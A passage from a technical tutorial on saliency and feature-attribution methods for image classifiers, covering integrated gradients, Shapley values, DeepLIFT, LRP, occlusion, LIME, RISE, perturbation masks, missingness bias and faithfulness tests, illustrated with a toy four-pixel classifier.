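Unlike rollout, relevance propagation is specific to a class. It distributes that class's score backward through the layers, giving each input to a calculation a share according to its contribution. Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted this to transformers in 2021. They multiply each attention weight's share of the relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They then set negative products to zero, average over the heads, add the identity matrix and multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

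A simpler version from the same researchers uses the attention weight in place of its relevance. In the example, the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to the two attention weights is (−1, 3). Multiplying by the weights gives (−0.6, 1.2), and setting the negative value to zero leaves (0, 1.2), so the map highlights the cat. For "dog" the same steps give (1.2, 0). The method separates the two classes, but like Grad-CAM with its final ReLU, it discards the evidence against each. Its map is also coarse, with one value per patch.

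## Contribution measured against a baseline image

A class activation map divides a class score among the cells of a coarse grid. Contribution methods aim to do the same for single pixels. They compare the image x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and give each pixel a share of the difference between the two class scores:

[sum of the shares over all pixels] = S(x) − S(x′)

This condition is called completeness. A pixel that lowers the score gets a negative share. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by arguing that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

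In the four-pixel classifier, a black image scores 0 for class s, so with a black baseline the shares have to add up to the full score of 4.4.

### Why gradient times input fails

The simplest candidate multiplies each pixel's rate by its brightness:

share of pixel i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, these products are exactly right, because each is one term of the sum. In the example they are (−2, 1.8, 0, −1.4), which add up to −1.6 instead of 4.4. The blank pixel correctly gets 0, but pixels 1 and 4 get negative shares even though they add 1 and 1.6 to the score.

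Above half brightness, a pixel with brightness x adds 3 − 2x to the score of s. Gradient times input gives only −2x, leaving out the 3. This happens for pixels 1 and 4, which accounts for the missing 6. The 3 comes from the constants inside the detectors. In a ReLU network without such constants, the products of gradient and input would add up to the score.

### Integrated gradients

The rate at the finished image describes only the end of the change from black. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows the whole change. It fades the baseline into the image, averages each pixel's rate along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

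IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · [average of ∂S/∂x_i over the images x′ + α(x − x′), with α from 0 to 1]

The shares add up to S(x) − S(x′) because both come from adding the same small effects, in different orders. If the fade is divided into tiny steps, each pixel's effect on the score in a step is its current rate times its change in value. Adding these effects over all pixels gives the score's change in that step, and adding those changes over all steps gives S(x) − S(x′). Adding over the steps first, separately for each pixel, gives the shares. CAM relies on the same exchange of sums, with feature maps in place of steps.

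Pixel 4 goes from 0 to 0.7. Its rate is 4 for the first five sevenths of the way and −2 for the rest, an average of about 2.29. Multiplying this average by 0.7 gives a contribution of 1.6.

Software replaces the average with a sum over m evenly spaced images:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · [sum of ∂S/∂x_i at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m]

Each step takes one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, and advise checking that the shares add up to the difference in scores. In the example, the total is 3.32 with 5 steps, 4.14 with 25 and 4.37 with 125.

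The result depends on the baseline:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, black baseline | Integrated gradients, white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | | −1.6 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

A white image scores 4 for s, so a white baseline leaves only 0.4 to divide among the pixels. The blank pixel now counts against the class, because a white pixel in its place would add 1 to the score. Pixel 1 gets nothing because it is already white. Both columns are correct, but they measure contributions against different baselines.

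The black column is identical to the CAM of s because a black pixel activates neither detector and because what each pixel adds to the score does not depend on the others. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, prove that when a score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's share is the same for every path from the baseline to the image.

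Detectors in real networks combine neighboring pixels, so the path matters. Suppose a score equals the brightness of the darker of two pixels, which have values of 0.3 and 0.9. Along the straight fade from black, the first pixel is always the darker one, so it gets the whole 0.3. Brightening the first pixel fully and then the second would give the whole 0.3 to the second. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same example with inputs of 1 and 3.)

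On a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, Sundararajan and colleagues judged by eye that integrated gradients reflected the distinctive features of objects better than gradient times input. They also applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The map concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions, with positive shares around their edges and negative ones inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. But these signs are relative to the black baseline, and another baseline could reverse some of them. This happened to the pixels ranked next to pixel 3 when gray replaced black, because an evenly gray image at half brightness has the maximum score, s = 8, so no pixel can have a positive share.

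### Testing the axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated a bad map from a badly behaved network or from the effects of unnatural test images. They therefore argued from axioms, conditions that any good method should meet:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference in scores.
- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a nonzero share. A companion condition, often called dummy, gives zero to a pixel that never affects the score.
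- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same map.
- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.

Completeness does not imply sensitivity, although the original paper says it does. A rule that assigned the entire difference in output to pixel 1 would be complete, but it would violate sensitivity whenever only pixel 2 differed from the baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the implication does hold for integrated gradients, because a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero.

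Sensitivity rules out plain gradients, which are zero wherever a detector's response has leveled off. It also rules out DeconvNet and guided backpropagation.

Implementation invariance is the most debatable of the four. It makes sense if the question is how the output depends on the pixels. But two networks with identical outputs can have different feature maps and therefore different CAMs, and that difference may matter to someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answer.

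Linearity allows two classes to be compared by subtracting their maps. With a black baseline, the map of t is (2, 0, 0, 0.8). Subtracting it from the map of s gives (−1, 1.8, 0, 0.8), which divides s's lead of 1.6 over t among the pixels. Pixel 1 supports s but supports t more, so it counts against choosing s over t. The same subtraction does not work for probabilities, because softmax is not a weighted sum.

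Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive. They prove that any method with these two properties and linearity gives approximately

(x_i − x′_i) · ∂S/∂x_i

when the score is close to a linear function of the pixels (and the method does not react too strongly to small changes in the score). They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to trace edges, could then carry over to every such method. For a linear score, though, it is hard to see what other division would deserve the name of contribution. Their bound on the deviation also grows with the number of input values, so it constrains little in a photograph with 150,528 of them unless the network is very nearly linear.

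The axioms also do not single out integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from baseline to image, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and dummy. They based this claim on a theorem about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim is false as stated, because the theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share, whereas class scores can fall as pixel values rise.

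A path that overshoots a pixel's final value shows the problem. If the score is the product of two pixels, both at 0.5, a path from a black baseline can brighten the first to 1, then the second to 0.5, then darken the first back to 0.5. The first pixel's share is then −0.25 and the second's is 0.5, which add up to the score of 0.25. The first share is negative although brightening that pixel never lowers the score. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom that forbids such negative shares. The remaining methods are averages over paths on which no pixel's brightness reverses direction. Integrated gradients is one of them, and its straight path treats interchangeable pixels equally, but so do other methods in the group.

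The axioms also do not guarantee a stable map. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLUs or max-pooling, a small change to the image can change the integrated gradients disproportionately.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to an image, the method adds the pixels to the baseline one at a time and records how much each addition changes the score. It then averages over every possible order:

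share of pixel i = [sum over all sets J without i] (|J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d!) · (v(J and i) − v(J))

Here d is the number of pixels, |J| is the number of pixels in the set J, and v(J) is the score when only those pixels are present. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the pixels in which exactly the pixels in J come before pixel i.

In the four-pixel classifier, Shapley values with a black baseline are again (1, 1.8, 0, 1.6), because the order in which pixels are added does not matter. In the example of the darker pixel, whichever pixel is added second gets the whole 0.3, so each gets 0.15 on average, whereas integrated gradients gave 0.3 and 0. Shapley values treat both pixels as necessary, while integrated gradients credit only the pixel that limited the score. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

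Calculating Shapley values for single pixels takes too much computation to be practical. The pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, the best-known family of methods for estimating Shapley values, therefore usually treats groups of pixels as units when applied to images.

The method also needs a definition of "absent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three. An absent pixel can take its value from one fixed baseline, from other images regardless of the present pixels, or from values that are plausible given the present pixels. If the absent pixel is in the middle of a blue sky, the fixed baseline might make it black and a random image might make it green. A plausible value would be blue, so the pixel would hardly seem to matter. The last two definitions agree only if pixels are independent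 of one another, which they never are in photographs. Plausible values avoid unnatural images, but finding them requires a model of what pixels usually look like together.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need only one backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network on the image and on the baseline, and records how much each unit's input and output change between them. In the backward pass, it replaces each unit's gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. Because this ratio covers the whole change from baseline to image, it can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero, so DeepLIFT can still measure a pixel's contribution when a unit's output has leveled off.

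LRP is the relevance propagation that Chefer, Gur and Wolf adapted to transformers. In its basic form, each input to a unit gets a share of the unit's relevance R (the part of the class score that has reached the unit) in proportion to what it added to the unit's total:

share of input i = R · (x_i · w_i) / [sum of x · w over all the unit's inputs]

The shares can become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. A common variant, LRP-ε, limits this by adding a small number to the denominator. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that LRP-ε matches gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms. In networks with bias terms, the result depends on whether the method assigns part of the relevance to them.

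Each detector in the four-pixel classifier has only one pixel as input, so there is nothing to divide within it. DeepLIFT with a black baseline gives (1, 1.8, 0, 1.6), for both of the constructions that gave different maps with guided backpropagation. Its dependence on construction appears when a unit combines several inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function of two inputs:

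f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

They differ only in where they subtract 1. Both give 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Shares for f | Shares for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

Every row adds up to 1, but DeepLIFT's attributions change with the construction. Gradients obey the chain rule, so backpropagation can combine rates across layers without the result depending on the steps in between. Ratios of large differences generally do not combine this way. LRP has the same problem. If a user considers the difference between f and g irrelevant, these methods save computation but make part of the map arbitrary.

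### What the shares cannot tell a user

With a black baseline, pixels 2 and 4 have similar shares, 1.8 and 1.6, but slightly brightening pixel 2 raises the score of s, while slightly brightening pixel 4 lowers it. A positive share therefore does not show whether slightly brightening a pixel will raise or lower the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen with any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in their sense if, when a score is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the share it would get if its function were explained alone. They also assume that the possible classifiers form a moderately rich class, which means roughly that the score can bend often enough. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

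In the four-pixel classifier, for example, completeness and linearity force the share of pixel 4 to be the amount it adds at brightness 0.7 minus the amount it adds at 0. Suppose the classifier also has a detector that responds only when pixel 4's brightness is between 0.65 and 0.75. Its response rises steeply from negative to positive, crossing 0 at exactly 0.7. The scores and shares for this image stay the same, but brightening pixel 4 slightly now raises the score of s. A user who has only the map cannot distinguish the two classifiers, so any rule for guessing the direction from the map gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one.

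According to the theorem, the lowest probability of a correct answer among classifiers for which the answer is yes and the lowest among those for which it is no add up to at most 1, which flipping a coin achieves. The result also covers two practical questions, namely which change to an input would alter the decision and whether the classifier relies on a feature it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on the exact question and then running the classifier repeatedly on altered inputs. In the example, one run with a brighter pixel 4 is enough.

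The theorem rules out a guaranteed inference from the shares to the classifier's behavior near the image. It concerns the worst classifier in the class, so it does not show that the maps of a particular trained network are uninformative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* incorrectly describes the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions, but integrated gradients satisfies both conditions.

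*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that this result is unsurprising, since nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a highly nonlinear function. It gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, trace the difficulty to the complexity of the classifier. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some behavior on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves open. Gradients are uninformative if the classifier could be any differentiable function, because a tiny change to the function near the image can produce any gradient there without affecting a given set of other predictions. They become informative if the gradient is bounded and cannot change faster than a known rate.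 SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited.

These proofs are for tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work, but one of their examples is relevant to photographs. If two features always have equal values in the data, SHAP still evaluates combinations in which they differ. Someone could freely change the function on those combinations, and thereby its SHAP values, without affecting any prediction on real data. Neighboring pixels are seldom exactly equal, but most combinations of pixels from different images also never occur in a photograph. The practical advice is to report, along with the map, how stable the classifier is near the image.

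The theorem does not apply to some other methods. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites it as a reason to give up completeness and linearity, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property. The theorem therefore does not prove that these methods fail, but their scores may still be uninformative.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one can largely stand in for another, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each trained model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and order every pair of features. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the feature that SHAP ranked first changed between trainings. The paper proposes reporting ties between interchangeable features.

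### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. The second condition is necessary because an adversarial example can have a near-zero score for "elephant" while containing a carefully made pattern, and the map would include traces of that pattern if the example were used as the baseline. They used a black image for object recognition and considered random noise a reasonable alternative.

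With a black baseline, integrated gradients misses black objects, just as gradient times input does. A simple correction is to average the maps for a black and a white baseline. In the example this gives (0.5, 1.3, −0.5, 1.1), which sums to 2.4, the score of 4.4 minus the baselines' average score of 2. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines, usually training images. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews this work and notes that each baseline implies a different idea of what missing information means. Averaging makes the map depend less on any one image, but someone still has to choose which images to average.

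In the four-pixel classifier, the pixels do not interact and the classifier treats them alike, so changing a uniform baseline shifts all the shares by the same amount and does not change their ranking. In real networks the ranking can change considerably. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet images with an 18-layer network. It used a measure that is higher when restoring the top-ranked pixels quickly raises the prediction and removing them quickly lowers it.

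| Method | Black baseline | Average color | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary integrated gradients did worst with a black baseline, and replacing it with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled the result. The spectral version, which introduces coarse structure before fine detail, varied least across baselines and did best with black.

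### Choosing a path

The path affects only how the total attribution is divided among the pixels, because the baseline determines the total. Most alternatives to the straight path are designed to avoid noisy gradients or unnatural intermediate images. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with small gradients first. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

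The shape of the path also determines which pixels can get credit. If every pixel changes steadily from its baseline value to its final value, a pixel whose two values are equal never changes and gets zero credit. Such a pixel can get nonzero credit if its value changes along the path and then returns. This can happen when the path gradually sharpens the image or when a generative model produces the intermediate images.

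Kavak and Wachinger argue that the reported gains of generative methods come mostly from the baseline. These methods usually start from a noise image instead of a black one, so they change the baseline and the path together. One influential justification for curved paths is based on optimal transport, the lowest-cost way of turning one distribution of images into another. Kavak and Wachinger show that with the usual squared-distance cost, the optimal paths are straight lines, so an exact version of the method would be ordinary integrated gradients with a different baseline.

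They also find flaws in particular methods. DDPath averages the gradients without weighting them by step size, so its shares no longer add up to the difference in scores. DiffIG trains its path generator on the same kind of test later used to evaluate its maps. In their benchmark, averaging over straight paths from 16 random noise images gave the best overall results and required no generative model.

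## The effect of removing parts of the image

Removal methods measure the importance of a region R by how far the class score drops when a fill, such as plain gray, covers it:

effect of region R = S(x) − S(x with R covered by a fill)

The fill serves as a baseline image, but only inside R. In the four-pixel classifier, painting one pixel black lowers the score of s by 1, 1.8, 0 or 1.6, depending on the pixel. These drops equal the shares from integrated gradients with a black baseline. In a real network pixels interact, so the effect of hiding one part depends on which others are visible. The main methods differ in how they choose the parts to hide together.

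### Hiding one square at a time

Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the feature map with the strongest response responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheels lowered the probability of the correct class the most. The strongest response inside a network therefore doesn't reliably show what the decision depends on.

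*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64 × 64 pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 image, the window has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, each requiring one run of the network. The map depends on the size of the window. Selvaraju and colleagues tried windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", which may mean that those regions contained evidence for another class.

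### Hiding random combinations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results. Software first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME grays out random sets of these segments, runs the classifier on each altered image z, and fits a weighted sum

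g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is gray. The fit minimizes

[sum over altered images] exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the class probability and D is the distance between the altered image and the original, so altered images closer to the original count more in the fit. The fitted weights are the saliency map. LIME gives only a few segments a nonzero weight to keep the map readable.

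Google's Inception network gave a photograph containing an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME's map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable. LIME took about ten minutes to produce each explanation.

LIME cannot identify a reason that isn't located in any particular segment. For example, if a classifier labels all sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding segments will not show that the color is responsible. LIME's weighted sum can also fit the classifier badly, even near the original image, but a user can check the fit by looking at the errors on the altered images.

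RISE needs neither segments nor a fitted model. It multiplies the image by random masks, and a pixel's importance is the classifier's average output when the pixel is visible:

importance of pixel i = [sum over N masks of f(x · M) · M(i)] / (N · average mask value)

RISE starts each mask as a 7 × 7 grid of cells that are on or off with equal probability, then enlarges the grid smoothly and shifts it at random. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided switching single pixels on and off because such fine changes can have adversarial effects and the number of possible masks would be enormous. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that RISE's formula is exactly the average output with the pixel visible if one ignores the intermediate values that enlarging creates.

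ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training images contained few black sheep. They also show failures in which the background of the map is noisy, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible masks.

RISE gives an irrelevant pixel the average score of a masked image rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels are meaningful. With masks that hide each pixel half the time, the formula gives (2.7, 3.1, 2.2, 3.0) for the score of s in the four-pixel classifier, where 2.2 is the value of the blank pixel.

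### When either part is enough

Hiding one part at a time fails when an image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the score is min(1, a + b) and both inputs are 1. Removing either input, by setting it to 0, leaves the score at 1. The gradient is also zero, because the sum is 2 and a small change to either input keeps it above 1. Both methods give each input zero importance, even though removing both inputs lowers the score from 1 to 0.

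Integrated gradients avoids this mistake. As it fades both inputs in from 0, the score rises only during the first half of the fade, so each input gets 0.5. Shapley values give the whole score to whichever input is added first, then average over both orders, so each input again gets 0.5. But both methods also give each input 0.5 in the opposite case, a score of a · b, where neither input raises the score without the other.

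| Measure | Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | Both are needed: a · b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when one input is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A part of the image is necessary if removing it makes the score collapse, and sufficient if it can maintain the score alone. If the score for two inputs a and b is min(1, a + b), each input is sufficient and neither is necessary, while the reverse is true if the score is a · b. Assigning each input a 0.5 share of the score does not distinguish these cases.

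LIME counts images close to the original more heavily, and this separates the two cases. If D² is the number of removed inputs and σ is 1, the weight it gives each input falls to 0.27 for min(1, a + b) and rises to 0.73 for a · b. In the redundant case this brings LIME closer to the sliding window's mistake, because the only image that shows the inputs matter is the one with both removed, which counts least.

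Removing one feature at a time can also miss the features that matter to a trained classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees to classify product reviews and limited them to ten words per prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

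### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the region to hide instead of sampling it. Their mask m gives each pixel a value from 1 (visible) to 0 (hidden, usually by blurring), and gradient descent adjusts these values. One version, deletion, looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class probability f:

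minimize λ · [sum of 1 − m(i)] + f(x masked by m)

The other, preservation, looks for the smallest region that maintains it:

minimize λ · [sum of m(i)] − f(x masked by m)

For min(1, a + b), deletion has to hide both inputs, while preservation keeps only one. For a · b, deletion hides only one input and preservation has to keep both. Comparing the two masks can therefore reveal redundancy. But when either of two equivalent parts is enough, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the part left out looks irrelevant. Repeated searches on the same image can give different results, as *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) shows for a similar objective.

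Attackers also make adversarial examples by searching for a small change that destroys a score, and an unrestricted search for a mask finds these adversarial changes. In one picture, the mask added sharp artificial shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalize abrupt changes between neighboring values, and shift the mask slightly at random. The search takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

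For "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi hid each object by hand, the spoon had the larger effect, and the training images seem to show more spoons than jars. In 3,558 animal photographs, the eyes were on average more salient than the feet in all 76 classes. Applying the masks to 5,000 adversarial images restored the network's original answer 41% of the time.

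The constant λ makes these masks hard to interpret, because it trades probability against area and nothing determines the right rate. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead:

m_a = the smooth mask that keeps a fraction a of the image and gives the highest class score

To keep the mask to a chosen area, they sort its values and penalize any difference from a list of zeros followed by as many ones as that area requires. They compute masks for six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and choose the smallest mask that gives a classifier score at least as high as the whole image does. In principle, no smaller smooth mask would reach that score, but gradient descent can miss better masks, and a smaller area between the six tested might also be enough.

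Keeping only about 15% of a picture of a porcupine gave a higher score than the whole picture, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. A small region was therefore close to both sufficient and necessary for this score.

| Method | What it hides | Runs of the network per map |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | One square | 441 |
| LIME | Random sets of segments | 1,000–5,000 |
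| RISE | Random areas, about half the image | 4,000–8,000 |
| Meaningful perturbations | An optimized region | 300, each with a backward pass |
| Extremal perturbations | An optimized region of fixed area | 1,600 per area, each with a backward pass |

The methods without a backward pass need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on a classifier whose weights are secret.

### The missing-pixel problem

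All of these methods assume that the fill removes information without adding any. In the four-pixel classifier, replacing a pixel with half-brightness gray raises the score of s by 1, 0.2, 2 or 0.4, depending on the pixel, because s responds most strongly to that gray. With photographs, there is the further problem that a picture with black squares in it is unlike anything in the training set. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that a classifier might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. A drop in the score may therefore come from the fill rather than from the loss of what it covers.

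Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on ImageNet by removing 16 × 16 pixel patches. As they blacked out random patches, ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. They also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so lost evidence was probably not the main cause of the changes.

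With a vision transformer, researchers can leave out the vectors of hidden patches instead of filling the patches in. The predictions of ViT-S, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, mostly stayed the same when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. ViT-S did less well when the patches were blacked out instead of left out, but it was still much more stable than ResNet-50.

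Replacing black with the average color, one random color per image or a random color per pixel changed the convolutional network's results little. Blurring reduced the bias but left information behind, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize the objects in completely blurred images. VGG-16 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed the same bias.

A generative model can fill the removed region with realistic content. But if a dog's body is still visible, the model may paint the face back in, and the score will stay high even if the classifier relies on the face. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, considers generative filling and blurring good candidates, but notes that the field has not agreed on a best method.

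The choice of fill can determine the saliency map. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colors and found that the top-ranked patches for different colors overlapped hardly more than random selections would. When they blacked out the top-ranked patches, ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally often whether the ranking came from LIME on ResNet-50, LIME on ViT-S or chance. Optimized masks did no better. On ViT-S, with patches left out instead of blacked out, LIME's ranking for that network was clearly the best.

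The ResNet-50 test also uses black patches, so it may miss information that the rankings contain. After Jain and colleagues retrained the network with half of the patches blacked out, the retrained network's LIME ranking did beat the others, but this result is for a different classifier.

Black fills can bias transformers too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that black patches pushed a transformer for brain scans toward "healthy" even when the tumor was still visible. They leave the network and the fill unchanged and correct the class scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the complete one. This improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP. But they fit to the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumor,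 so the correction may also hide some of the real effect of removing it.

### Learning the order of removal

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network to output the order of removal directly, which avoids a new search for every image. Their method, AHA, optimizes two common measures of a map's quality. Deletion is the classifier's average probability for the class as pixels are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. Insertion is the average probability as pixels are added in that order to a blank or blurred image, so higher is better. Training minimizes deletion minus insertion.

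Sorting makes this difficult, because a small change in a region's importance has no effect until two regions swap places. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking during training. It compares each region's importance aᵢ with a target value pⱼ for each rank by computing

exp(−(aᵢ − pⱼ)² / τ)

It then rescales the table until every row and column sums to 1. Training also adds random noise to explore other orders. Suppose two regions have importances of 0.6 and 0.9, the targets are 1 and 0.5, and τ is 0.1. The first step hides 82% of the second region and 18% of the first. Any change in the importances shifts this mixture slightly, which gives training a gradient to follow.

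The training ranks the cells of a grid, whose size varies from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28, because ranking single pixels could exploit artifacts of the classifier. Training takes about 4.5 hours per classifier on four graphics cards. The table gives results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, averaged over black, mean-color and blurred fills. TIS removes sets of patch vectors, and MDA optimizes the same two measures separately for each image.

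| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 0.251 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three further training steps on the image | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.547 |

On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.591 against 0.627). Covering AHA's top-ranked regions weakened the prediction more, but showing only those regions supported the class less well. AHA may have learned where a fill most disrupts a convolutional network, and so may be exploiting the missing-pixel problem.

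AHA trains on the test used to judge it, so Schinagl and colleagues also evaluate it with other tests. On ROAD, which fills removed areas with noisy values estimated from their surroundings, AHA narrowly beat TIS, 0.555 to 0.543. Its maps also matched object outlines about as well as MDA's. But ROAD is another removal test, and matching the object does not show that a map is faithful to the classifier. AHA also processes the image with DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, which could supply accurate outlines regardless of what the classifier uses.

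In a transfer experiment on ViT-B/16, a version of AHA trained for a different transformer, ViT-B/32, scored 0.650 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 for the version trained for ViT-B/16 and 0.624 for MDA, which was optimized on ViT-B/16 itself. A map made without access to a classifier can thus outscore one optimized on it. Schinagl and colleagues think that accurate classifiers rely on similar evidence. If so, a high score mainly shows that a map marks this shared evidence, and is less informative about what is peculiar to one network.

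Another test introduced a peculiarity by training ViT-B/16 further with a white circle in every picture of sunglasses. An AHA network trained on the original classifier at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The circle appeared in its maps only after further training steps on each image with the altered classifier.

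## How the faithfulness of saliency maps is measured and compared

Schinagl and colleagues had put the white circle into the sunglasses pictures themselves, so they had a good idea of what a faithful map would highlight. Nobody has that advantage with an ordinary classifier. Researchers therefore rely on tests, which answer three different questions:

- Does the map cover the object?
- Does it match what the classifier uses?
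- Does it rank pixels better than chance?

A map can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### Matching the object

The pointing game counts a hit when a map's peak falls on the object, while ImageNet's localization task uses box overlap. Other measures count how many of a map's top pixels fall on the object, using either the top 1,000 pixels or as many as the object contains.

In the usual pointing game, a saliency method is given the class of an object in the image, so the game doesn't test whether the method can recognize that a class is absent. Selvaraju and colleagues added this test by making maps for the network's five most likely classes. They let a method reject a class if the maximum value in that class's map was below a threshold, and counted rejecting an absent class as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, a slower method that traces a class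 back through the layers using probabilistic winner-take-all choices. For classes that were not in the image, c-MWP highlighted arbitrary regions.

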